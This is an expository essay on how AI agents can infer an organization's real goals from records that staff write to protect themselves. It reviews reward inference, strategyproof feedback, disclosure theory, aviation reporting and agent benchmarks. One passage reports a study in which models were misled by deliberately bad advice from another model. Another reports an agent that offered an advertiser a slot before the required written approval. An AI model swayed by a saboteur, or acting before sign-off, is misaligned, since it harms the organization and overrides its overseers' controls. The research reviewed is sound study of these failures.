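A developer can train a system on examples where people's goals are known, without assuming a model of how people behave. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do this with simulated robot arms. Each training example pairs behavior with the reward function behind it, and the system learns to predict the reward function from the behavior. They prove that, with enough data and under standard technical conditions, this method infers the reward function as well as the behavior allows, however badly people pursue their goals.

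In one experiment, the system had to infer that an object should go to a certain place, but the demonstrator only reached toward the place and never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred goal covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for a robot that had the true goal. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

Schwarzer and colleagues also found that consistent errors do less harm than random ones. When demonstrators always reached for a point offset from the goal by the same rule, the system learned to undo the offset. Similarly, a euphemism in a record is harmless if everyone uses it in the same way. If clerks used "billing error" only for waivers, a trained reader could translate it. But 160 of the 400 cases really were billing errors, so even a trained reader can't tell from the record which cases were waivers.

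The method needs a large set of known answers, which is much easier to get in a simulator than in an office. Most of the robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 examples of the correct reward. No comparable set of companies with known aims exists, and to build one, someone would first have to decide whether a company's aims are those in its charter or those of its managers. The guarantee also requires that people behave the same way during training and use. Clerks who hear that a new agent reads their notes may start to write differently, and nothing would alert a system trained on their old notes to the change.

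### Staff who want to steer the agent

The writers discussed so far feared other people. Once an agent decides how a company treats its customers, staff also have a reason to influence the agent. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in the common training method where people compare a model's outputs and training favors the ones they prefer. They assume that each person who gives feedback wants the final model to suit their own preferences and will misreport those preferences if doing so helps.

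They show that existing methods can be manipulated, and that in the worst case one strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a person who disagrees with everybody else pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains great influence over the rest of the decision.

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *m* people achieves at most 1/*m* of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be useless.

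With some extra assumptions, medians work better. Suppose five departments rate how urgently the company should answer complaints, and their honest ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6. If the last department reports 10 to get more attention, the average rises from 3.6 to 4.4, but the median stays at 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a cautious version of this rule leaves little to gain from misreporting, and that its results approach the best possible as the number of people and the amount of feedback grow.

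Taking the median protects an agent against a few people with unusual goals, but not against a fear that most people share. If four of the five departments understate their complaint counts because they fear the same director, the median will be too low.

### When silence is bad news

An agent also has to interpret what people did not write. Economists have a theory of this, developed mainly to study how companies decide what to tell investors. Its best-known result is that silence can reveal everything that was withheld.

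In a simple example, every team in a company has a customer satisfaction score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. A team can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. If readers assume that a silent team is average, every team above 50 will publish. The silent teams now average 25, so those above 25 will publish too, and this continues until only teams with the worst possible score stay silent. Economists call this *unraveling*. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits the idea to two papers from 1981 and explains that unraveling requires people to be able to prove any true claim.

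A team usually can't prove that it has no score. If some teams never ran a survey, a team with a bad score can pretend to be one of them. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) sets out the standard model, from papers of 1985 and 1988, in which readers value silence at

P(has a score | silent) × average hidden score + P(has no score | silent) × average of all scores.

Teams publish only if their score is better than this. Solving the equation for scores between 0 and 100 gives these results.

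| Share of teams that have a score | Teams stay silent if they score below | Chance that a silent team is hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A team that reports no score probably doesn't have one if only half the teams do, but if nearly all of them do, it is very likely withholding a bad score.

People may also stay silent because disclosure would harm them, whether their news is good or bad. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines several earlier models by giving each sender a private cost of disclosure, *c*, which others can only guess. This cost is close to exposure in the writer model. A sender with news worth *x* discloses only if *x* − *c* is at least the value readers assign to a silent sender. So a manager with a score of 70 and a cost of 40 will stay silent if readers credit silent teams with 35. The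 manager has good news but may have a boss who resents people who draw attention to themselves.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that unraveling can still happen despite costs, for instance when extremely bad outcomes are common enough that silence would suggest a disaster. They also fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which companies would never volunteer if the classical models without random costs were right.

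Silence therefore suggests bad news when the author almost certainly had the information, could have recorded it easily and safely, and had something to gain from a good result. If every school in a group reports its number of falls to head office each month, and one leaves the box blank in January, an agent should suspect that people fell. The agent learns very little from a staff chat in which nobody mentions falls.

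Readers often misjudge what an omission means. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the recipients weren't skeptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Agents that read archives seldom get feedback, because nobody tells them afterward what was left out.

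The theory also assumes that people can withhold the truth but can't write something false. The caretaker can write his usual line whatever he did that morning, so his log could be complete for years without any unraveling.

### Whether language models already read between the lines

A capable language model has been trained on a great deal of careful, evasive and self-serving prose, so it may already allow for these distortions without being given a formula. If people share assumptions about what others want and how they err, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, the model has probably learned many of them from human writing. It may well start with a sensible guess about how nervous clerks write.

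Wu and colleagues tested whether models use such knowledge. In short invented scenarios, somebody recommends a product, and the model is told how close that person is to the listener and how much they earn from the recommendation. GPT-4o's judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with those of an ideal reasoner that had the same beliefs about the speaker. On 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, the correlations for the three models tested were below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped, but the best correlation was still only 0.31. The models generally did better with short transcripts than with long ones, so they may do poorly with a whole archive.

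Courtroom questioning is closer to a protective record, because witnesses know the other side will use their words against them. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) asked models to judge who gained and who lost from each exchange in a cross-examination. The models' average scores on three such measures were between 0.13 and 0.27, below the level of agreement among people. Explicit reasoning tended to make the models worse at noticing losses.

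The models in those tests are now old, but newer ones have a related weakness. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as finding a genuine listing among online scams. The models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, but their success rate fell by an average of 41 percentage points when another model gave them deliberately bad advice. Yet the same models could tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, giving bad advice an average of −0.47 and good advice 0.54.

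Robinson and colleagues therefore built a system that separates these steps. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second, which omits the adviser's argument, rates that action, and a third determines what the agent would do by itself. The system uses Bayes' rule to update its trust in the adviser. If trust starts at 0.5 and the advised action gets a rating of −0.5, trust falls to about 0.44, and it keeps falling if the bad advice continues. This recovered 36 of the lost points, twice as many as a simple warning in the instructions, but the models also gained less from good advice. An outright saboteur is easier to catch than a clerk who writes "billing error", because the agent can inspect a proposed action but not last year's bill.

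Models may also judge people's motives too generously. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used stories about an employee who discovers a colleague's misconduct and may report it. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of human readers thought the employee wanted to harm or embarrass the colleagues involved. The open model Gemma 4 12B suggested this in at most 1% of its answers, but in 55% to 93% when the story included a grudge. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated an employee who spoke up as less hostile and less selfish than people did.

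Wu and Shi also looked at Gemma's internal activity and found little sign of unstated suspicion. Asking it to be frank would therefore probably not help much, whereas giving it a reason for suspicion did. Writers protecting themselves often leave that reason out of their records. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers to be a perfect standard for the model. When the employee kept quiet, Gemma always mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people, so it might be quicker to suspect a silent clerk than a helpful one.

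If the clerks wrote all 400 "billing errors" in the same way, even a perfect reader could not tell which 240 were waivers. A language model can still help fill in the writer model. The water company could ask it, in a separate query without the case notes, how often clerks who feared an auditor would write "policy followed" about an exception. The answer would be an informed guess about clerks in general, so the agent should try several values to see whether its conclusion changes. Ten notes favor strict aims by 5,700 to 1 if clerks disguise none of their exceptions, but by only about 21 to 1 if they disguise half. An agent that would refuse a struggling customer at the higher figure might reasonably ask a manager at the lower one.

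## Collecting evidence that authors had less reason to shape

The water company could correct its waiver rate because somebody checked 50 "billing error" codes against better evidence. Most organizations have similar evidence, which people produced for another purpose or could not easily fake. Some of it is outside the archive an agent normally searches, and some doesn't exist until somebody collects it.

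### Six supplements to the archive

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how hard it would be for a person who fears blame to shape them. The order is a rough judgment and suits an agent looking for operative goals.

| Evidence | At the school | Its own bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Budgets, promotions and sanctions | What the school spent on grit, and whom it reprimanded | Managers fund and reward what they can measure |
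| 2. Customer outcomes | How many parents needed treatment after a fall | Weather and luck affect results, and only some people complain |
| 3. System logs | When the caretaker's key card opened the gate | Staff learn what the system counts |
| 4. Observation | What a visitor sees in three weeks with the caretaker | People may take more care while somebody watches |
| 5. Private working notes | The caretaker's pocket notebook | Notes are patchy, cryptic and candid only while they stay private |
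| 6. Interviews | What the caretaker says about icy mornings | People forget, guess and protect themselves |

Spending comes first because an organization has to give something up to do it. *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* (Orr, 2000) describes a small photocopier whose manufacturer sold it as able to copy onto card. It could for about a month, until the feeder wore down and card began to jam. Technicians could have rebuilt the feeder, but the manufacturer didn't give them the time or parts to do it often enough. An agent reading the sales material would think the manufacturer wanted customers to be able to copy onto card, but the parts budget suggests that it wouldn't pay much for this.

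Budgets can mislead too. Orr points out that a cheap part obviously saves money for the team that develops a machine, while a durable part saves money later, in repairs, where the saving is hard to prove or credit to anyone. An agent could infer from the spending that the company preferred fragile machines, when perhaps nobody had added up the costs over a machine's life. Actual spending is also better evidence than planned spending. The Swedish city, for example, budgeted for four projects and built one.

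Customers have no reason to protect the staff, so a copier that still works a month after a repair is good evidence about the repair. Complaints are weaker evidence, since patients the insurer had overpaid had no reason to complain.

Computers create system logs automatically, so nobody can soften the wording, but people can change their behavior to suit the log. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes "coffee badging", in which employees required to work at the office tap in with their card and leave soon afterward. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. An agent with only the earlier card data would overestimate how much work people did at the office.

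Private notes can be very candid, like the cards suburban police kept on teenagers they didn't arrest. But if managers can question an agent that reads such notes, the notes are no longer private. Their authors will probably start writing them for managers, so the agent may have only one chance to read candid notes.

Evidence near the top of the table rarely shows why something happened. If the school's spending on grit falls by half, the winter may have been mild, the supplier may have cut its prices, or the school may have decided to save money. The caretaker probably knows which. An agent that needs to know why should therefore give more attention to observation and interviews, although people can shape them more easily.

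### Orr's copier technicians

By 1984, Julian Orr of Xerox's Palo Alto research center was studying the company's repair technicians, according to Books in Progress. The company saw their work as "the directed rote repair of identical broken machines". Orr spent years accompanying them and concluded that they mostly looked after a three-way relationship between the customer, the machine and themselves. When a fault baffled them, they swapped "war stories" about similar cases until they found a possible explanation.

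In one popular story, a copier suddenly began making very faint copies. The technician could find no cause and finally changed the toner as a last resort. The copies then came out properly, which made no sense. Then a user mentioned that he had recently refilled the toner bottle, and showed the technician what he had used. It was toner for a different machine, in which all the electrical charges were reversed.

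Xerox measured its technicians' work by calls taken, calls closed, time and parts. In those records, this repair would appear as one closed call and some toner. An agent that learned from them might recommend new toner whenever copies were faint. The technicians told the story to remind themselves that something a person in the office did can cause a fault, and that they should ask.

An observer has to earn some trust to hear such stories. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) describes a later project in Denver, where Orr spent three weeks with four groups of technicians before a trial of portable radios. The technicians were wary of the company. They had to phone its dispatch office at least every two hours, and what they reported went into a record that counted toward their performance appraisals. Orr and Crowfoot thought this might sometimes inhibit the technicians. The project's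 planners resolved that the technicians could use any time the radios saved for their own purposes, but recognized that the company might increase the workload instead.

Geiger (2008), in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, notes that Orr set out to examine work solely from the worker's perspective, so readers learn much more about how technicians saw their managers than about how managers saw technicians. The technicians' stories are also selective. In a passage quoted by Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, Orr writes that technicians also told stories to claim seniority and show their competence. Strange faults and clever repairs make better stories than routine ones, so an agent that learned only from the stories would probably expect too many strange faults.

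Orr found that audiences who heard about the stories almost automatically wanted to put them in a database. Xerox did build one for sharing repairs, called Eureka. Cox, who compared published accounts and had no direct knowledge of the company, argues that it lost much of what the stories had contained. Technicians had improvised the stories together, and many were about customers. A Eureka entry had a problem, a cause and a solution, a named author, and approval from an expert. A bare entry for the faint copies could easily leave out the man with the wrong bottle. By most accounts the system was still useful, and Cox doesn't deny that it saved money.

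Orr also reports on technicians using a tool of this kind, which was good at giving them information but less good at collecting what they had learned. To contribute, a technician had to work out the general lesson of an experience, write it down and send it for review. Neither the designers nor the technicians who helped them had expected this to be difficult.

### Asking where a rule stops working

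Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a way to make such experience usable by an agent. They argue that organizations usually give an AI system the rule but leave out the cases where experienced staff know it fails. Their method compares a case where a rule held with one where it failed, to find what changed. They call it O-I-B-A-R, after its five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. The table follows their example of an upset customer and includes the two steps between BUT and ACTION.

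| Stage | What staff write down | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | A judgment that could fail, and where it applies | When a renewing customer disputes a price or refund, acknowledge their feelings before discussing solutions |
| IS | When the judgment holds | The customer is visibly upset and hasn't yet said what they want |
| BUT | A real case where it failed | A customer keeps asking for the refund amount and grows more frustrated as the sympathy continues |
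| Compare | What changed between the two | The kind of help the customer needs |
| Ask | The unknown fact, as a question | Does this customer need to be heard, or need a figure? |
| ACTION | What to do once somebody knows | For a figure, go straight to the amount, conditions and timing |
| RESULT | What happened, and what it changes | If the customer objects that similar customers got more, consider adding fairness |

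The failure has to be a real case, such as the customer who wanted a figure. Stating the opposite of the rule, as in "It doesn't work when customers aren't upset", adds no new fact. Ideally the two cases differ in only one thing that matters. If the second customer had also spent an hour on hold, staff would have to look for other cases to find out whether the wait or the missing figure caused the anger. Li and Zhao accept that real failures often have several causes, and that choosing between them takes human judgment.

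They also want staff to describe the mistake as a misjudgment, as in "We misjudged what the customer needed," because that teaches an agent to find out what the customer needs. Writing "Empathy was wrong" would teach it to stop being sympathetic, which would be bad for the next customer who needs to be heard.

Whether the agent needs help depends on the unanswered question, which Li and Zhao call a *suspension*. If a database contains the answer, the agent looks it up, and it may also be able to ask the customer. If only a person who understands the situation can judge, the agent passes that particular question on. An instruction to "escalate complex cases" then becomes "escalate when you can't reliably tell what the customer needs".

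A result can confirm the rule, change a threshold in it, or show that it lacks a variable. In the example, a customer who wants to know why others got more has shown that the decision depends on more than need.

The failed case helps a value-learning agent separate an aim from the usual way of achieving it. An agent that read only the rule and a thousand sympathetic replies could conclude that the company valued sympathy for its own sake. The failed case, in which the customer wanted a figure, suggests that the company mainly wanted to resolve the dispute.

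Staff may eventually stop reporting failures that reveal anything new, and Li and Zhao calculate what this implies. If *T* cases in a row reveal no new variable, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one will is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*T*).

After 100 such cases, the limit is about 3%. This assumes that the cases are independent, the work isn't changing, and staff report every failure. If staff hide four in five of the failures that would reveal something new, the limit rises to about 15%. Li and Zhao use the term "silence-induced false stability" for rules that appear complete only because people have stopped reporting failures.

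Li and Zhao warn that their own method could cause such silence. Unlike a story told over lunch, an O-I-B-A-R entry is a lasting record with a date and a result, and somebody may be able to trace it to a person years later. People may therefore withhold or sanitize accounts of the incidents that the organization most needs to learn from. Li and Zhao ask, among other things, whether organizations should keep these records apart from performance and disciplinary files.

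They also advise against letting a language model write the rule itself, because a fluent model can produce a plausible theory that nobody at the company holds. The model can more safely suggest possible failures and questions for staff to check.

Nobody has yet tested the method in an organization. Li and Zhao propose comparing ordinary rules with rules that include failures and questions, using real incidents and some cases where the tester withholds the crucial fact. They would treat it as evidence against the method if analysts couldn't agree on which variables mattered, or if an ordinary checklist worked as well.

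### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation has spent fifty years trying to get people to report mistakes that could count against them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces this effort partly to a United Airlines incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. Only people at United had heard about the incident. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program and promised to waive some penalties for people who used it.

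Many people in aviation didn't trust the promise. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, recounts that they had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the FAA, which could punish them. So the FAA asked NASA, a research organization, to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others send their reports to NASA. Two analysts screen each one within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details, which would be impossible with an anonymous form. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, date-stamps and returns the slip with the reporter's name, and destroys the original report. Its analysts are not allowed to have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than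 two million reports.

The protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not use a report to punish anybody, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same violation in another way, for example from a controller. It will then impose no fine or license suspension if the person meets four conditions:

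- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The returned slip provides that proof. The FAA can still make a formal finding of violation, so a pilot who has used the waiver once may be unable to use it again for five years. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The system therefore encourages candor mainly about mistakes that did no serious harm.

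NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, and the FAA warns that they are subjective. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. The FAA also says that some people may file a report to reduce their blame for breaking a rule, though it considers this increasingly rare. These reports are therefore protective records too, at least in people's reasons for filing them. People who think they broke a rule have an extra reason to file, so the database may contain too many violations compared with hazards that were nobody's fault.

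The database also doesn't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, so an agent shouldn't take the fall as evidence that safety improved. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards, but advises against using them to measure trends. An agent could learn from a single report that two runway signs are easy to confuse, but it couldn't learn from the whole database whether pilots confuse them more often than they did last year.

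NASA also interviewed pilots. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office, explains that NASA wanted to show that surveys could identify warning signs of accidents. A committee of the US National Academies found that pilots often seemed to round their answers, since unusually many of the numbers ended in 0 or 5. Some questions were vague, and others asked for facts that pilots could have learned only from an analysis after the flight. Redacting the answers to protect the pilots made some of these problems harder to correct, because the committee needed the unredacted answers to deal with them.

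Interviewers can get better evidence by asking about particular events. If they ask the caretaker "How often do you skip the steps?", he may guess or defend himself. Asking "What happened on the morning the gutter dripped?" gives him a specific event to recall, though he still has to believe that his answer won't end up in his appraisal.

### How people write when they know who is reading

An agent that learns from records may change the records it learns from next. If the caretaker hears that an AI is studying his log, he may write fuller entries, or he may make sure none of them is awkward. There is little direct evidence on which reaction is more common. In a related survey, Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems what happened when their organizations began keeping records for oversight.

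Twenty-two percent said that employees changed their behavior. Most of the examples they gave were welcome changes, such as staff recording customers' orders more carefully. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

An agent trained on a copy of that data from audit week would learn from numbers that staff never used in their work. If it had a history of changes, it could compare both versions to see which targets people felt they had to fake.

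The survey is weak evidence of how common any of this is. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and most had five years' experience or less. They were also describing their colleagues, who may have hidden what they did. The survey did not ask about records used to train AI. Staff might react less to training, which can seem remote. They might react more strongly if managers can question the agent about them, or if they expect it to take over their jobs, which would give them a reason to leave out the most useful part of what they know.

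A developer can partly deal with this by saving a copy of the archive from before staff heard about the agent. If near misses disappear from the log in the month the agent is announced, while parents keep slipping, the new reader is the likely cause. But the copy will slowly go out of date, and whatever people feared before the agent arrived will still have shaped it.

### Email polished by AI

Many employees now have an AI model draft or rewrite their messages, which can remove clues to what they were thinking. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, using a game in which players write emails as a human resources officer. In one scenario, the player has to refuse a new engineer a private office without dampening their enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the recipients and judged whether each email worked.

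People passed 23.5% of the time, while the two best models passed 48% and 54%. Emails that people drafted and models rewrote often did better than emails written by either alone, so employees have a good reason to use AI to write messages that an AI will read.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored more than 600 emails for empathy and formality. Human emails varied widely, and some were curt or annoyed. Most of the models' emails were formal and empathetic. When models rewrote human emails, they moved them toward that style and changed the most unusual ones the most.

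If a model rewrites all the email in an anonymized archive, Person 12's stiff messages to Person 3 may become as warm as the rest, and the agent loses the clue to their relationship. It could then mistake a tense office for an unusually considerate one.

The players had no careers at stake, and the study didn't follow a real company over time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may adapt their style to what AI readers reward, but they didn't test this. They found that larger models agreed more with each other about which emails worked, and this agreement could push writers in the same direction.

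A company could mark which messages a model has rewritten, so that an agent gives their tone less weight and pays more attention to what people asked for and when. Storing the drafts that people wrote before the model rewrote them would be more intrusive, because people often write something rude in a draft and then think better of it. People who knew that the company kept their drafts would also soon be careful in those too.

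### Candor, privacy and accountability

Collecting evidence secretly would avoid these reactions only until somebody found out, and it would deny people the chance to object to something that may affect their jobs. Staff have reason to worry even when a company collects evidence openly. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said their organizations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some said that record-keeping had left people depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

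Protecting people who report problems can limit what everyone else learns about those problems. In October 2026, the FAA finalized an order on safety information that companies and other groups voluntarily share through a partnership called the US Aviation Safety Team. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the order generally exempts this information from public records requests, possibly forever. The exemption covers risk assessments and meeting records as well as safety reports. The FAA argued that participants might otherwise hold back, leaving it unaware of new hazards. But passengers and journalists may now find it harder to learn whether an airline had warning of a problem.

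The order excludes information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, recklessness and substance abuse, and it lets the FAA publish findings without names. These limits preserve some accountability, but the public still relies on the FAA to decide what to release.

ASRS handles the conflict partly by leaving other duties in place, so people who report to NASA must still file any other reports the rules require. A school could do the same. The official accident report would still name the people involved, because a parent who slipped has a right to know what happened, and a separate confidential account could explain why the usual inspection hadn't been enough.

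An agent that could read both might undo the protection by matching dates and places. Removing the name would do little to protect the caretaker at a school that has only one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year, which makes a single pilot hard to identify. A school would have to pool its reports with those of many other schools and have somebody outside the schools receive them.

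Pooling loses local details, such as the gutter above these particular steps, and those details may be what matters. Li and Zhao's format could preserve some of them. The outside body would keep the caretaker's story confidential and send every school only the question drawn from it: "Could water reach the steps after the morning inspection?" The caretaker could answer that question at his own school without admitting to anything.

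## Testing an agent's reading and deciding when it should ask

Suppose a developer tests an agent on the caretaker's log by asking whether anybody inspected the front steps on January 14. The log has the usual line for that morning, so the developer marks "yes" as correct. An agent that believes every entry will pass. If the caretaker had only looked out of the window, an agent that rightly doubted the entry would be marked wrong. A test can detect misplaced trust in the record only if its correct answers come from another source.

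### Tests that take their answers from documents

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a purchasing assistant at an invented company. The researchers wrote nine documents, five containing a total of 11 rules and four that were irrelevant. The assistant had to create or refuse a purchase request in ten situations, each run four times.

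Without the documents, the agent complied with policy in 30% of runs. With ordinary retrieval, it complied in 70% or 80%, depending on the model. Splitting the policies into separate entries, each with one rule, the situations it covers and its purpose, raised compliance to 88% or 95%. The entries helped with rules that ordinary retrieval missed. For example, when an employee asked for notebooks without naming a budget, ordinary retrieval did not find the rule that every request needs one, because the rule was in a finance policy that had little in common with the request.

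Kirchdorfer and colleagues wrote the correct answers from the same policies, so their trial measures how well an agent finds stated goals. If staff at this company had quietly approved notebooks without a budget for years, an agent that followed their practice would have failed the trial. The researchers also propose adding expert-approved rules learned from past work, such as a correction that staff keep making. They didn't test this part, where protective records could do the most damage. At the water company, clerks coded hardship waivers as billing errors 240 times in a year, and the expert reviewing that habit might be a manager who is happy with it but doesn't want it in writing.

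*FINCH* (2025) tests AI models on 172 finance and accounting jobs. Many come from the emails and spreadsheets of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. A language model searched the emails for messages that stated a business goal, such as "revise the 2002 allocations", and mentioned an attached spreadsheet. Experts then rewrote each message as a clear instruction and prepared a finished file as the reference answer. GPT 5.1 Pro completed 38.4% of the jobs, but only 5.6% of those that combined four or more tasks.

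This tidying makes for a fair test of spreadsheet work, but it means the agent doesn't have to work out what the sender wanted. An employee who asked for new allocations may have wanted accurate figures or figures that would please a boss, and an agent that makes the requested change gets the same mark either way.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) have a better basis for the reference answers in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, because they planned the events in 30 simulated projects before generating 7,140 records about them. Typically, somebody shares a wrong figure, a colleague notices, and later messages correct it while an older page keeps the mistake. When sources conflicted, ten models given 10 retrieved records answered between 11.8% and 36.3% of questions correctly. With 50 records, the best result was 55.2%.

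These conflicts come from ordinary errors and revisions, and the right figure is usually somewhere in the files. At the water company, though, nobody wrote a message correcting the false billing errors. Lee and colleagues also included 87 questions that the records could not answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized 87% of these with 10 records, but its rate fell to 75% with 50, while the three other commercial models improved. An agent has to notice that an answer is missing before it can ask for one, and the caretaker's log makes this harder because it appears to contain the answer.

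### Simulated colleagues who know more than the files

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a job for a day in a simulated organization where language models play the agent's colleagues. These colleagues have their own goals and may withhold information or press the agent to do something it shouldn't. The 100 tasks cover 60 occupations and contain 566 checks on what the agent must or must not do.

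In one task, the agent schedules programs at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The sales manager has to agree in writing before anyone offers the advertiser another slot, a rule the agent could find in a contract in its files. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study, succeeded in one of three attempts and offered a slot too early in the other two.

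Astra 6.2 succeeded at least once on 84% of the tasks with three graded attempts, but succeeded all three times on only 50%. The eleven models passed an average of 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of the checks whose difficulty came from other people.

Some of the failures resemble believing a protective record. A language model classified the failures from the transcripts. It attributed 274 failed checks to agents that relied on summaries, logs or assumptions instead of asking the person who knew, and 205 to agents that acted on a record without verifying it against anything else. Together these were about 8% of the failures.

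Barres and colleagues therefore don't treat every record as the truth. But to keep the test fair, each check must cite a place in the simulated world where the agent could have learned what to do, so an agent can succeed by finding that reliable source. The water company may have no such source, since all the clerks feared the same auditor.

### Misreading honest signals

A newcomer can misunderstand an organization even when nobody there hides anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this in *NormGym* by placing an agent in a small simulated community, such as a café. Each community enforces one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as staying out of a marked area or queueing in a zigzag. The rule is unwritten and nobody tells the agent what it is, but anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see.

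After 200 steps, the agent has to run new errands without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so working out the rule was much harder than following it.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could go near members of another group. It kept this belief while others made 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only after getting a penalty itself. This suggests that models may learn poorly from archives, which consist almost entirely of what other people did.

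*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also copy habits nobody enforces. In its tests, a newcomer agent could discuss exam questions with a group only if it followed the group's hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". When individual members had their own quirks, the newcomer often copied those too. It did so even when the quirks interfered with the task, such as writing a sonnet before answering under a 200-word limit, and then it usually did worse at both answering the questions and following the rule. An agent like this might copy the caretaker's exact wording even if the school had only ever reprimanded him for leaving ice on the steps.

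In both studies, the community's reactions are honest. A red X always means that somebody broke the rule, so an agent that gets the rule wrong has misread good evidence. With a protective record, an agent can competently read the evidence at face value and still get the wrong answer. Better norm learning alone would not fix this and could make it worse, because the agent would pick up habits like those of the Phoenix schedulers sooner.

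### Successive drafts in real teams

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that worked for five months in the chats and documents of over 20 teams at a large technology company. They interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. The agent treated every shared file as equally current and authoritative. One user said it talked about old notes as if they were "the law of the land". It also flagged differences between successive drafts as contradictions, and one morning developers lost time to many comments about nonexistent errors.

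Telling the agent to trust only the latest approved version could fix this, but the agent would lose some of its best evidence about what the organization values. For example, the secretary's draft of the school board's minutes included the head teacher's remark about the caretaker's window, which was missing from the approved version. An agent should treat drafts as stages of one document and look at who changed what.

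The agent also affected where people wrote. Some participants moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels it could not read, and teams could add the tag #NoAgent to keep it from reading a message. These people distrusted the agent's discretion and did not necessarily fear blame, but the archive loses awkward subjects either way. Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with varied experiences, so their study can't show how common this was.

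### A paired-archive test

None of the tests reviewed here compares how an agent reads candid and protective accounts of the same events. A tester could build such a comparison around companies like the water company:

1. Invent 100 companies that charge late fees. Half want clerks to apply the policy strictly, and half want them to use their judgment. List each company's requests, what the clerk did about each one, and why.
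2. Pay one group of writers to record these events as notes for the next clerk. Tell a second group that an auditor will read their notes, and cut their pay for every exception the auditor questions.
3. Give each archive to a fresh copy of the same agent, with the same policies and instructions.
4. Have the agent infer what the company wants, handle 20 new requests, and estimate how likely it is to be right. Let it ask questions at a fixed price.
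5. Score its answers against the original events and aims.

Within each pair, only the writing differs. Real threats also change what people do, as with the unnecessary referrals for headaches, but a test that mixed the two effects couldn't distinguish a misleading record from an accurate record of what people did out of fear.

The frightened writers will probably leave some things out and disguise others, and their notes may sound different. Extra archives would show which of these differences matter.

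| Extra archive | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Candid notes with as many facts removed at random as the frightened writers left out | Whether the agent did worse only because it had less to read |
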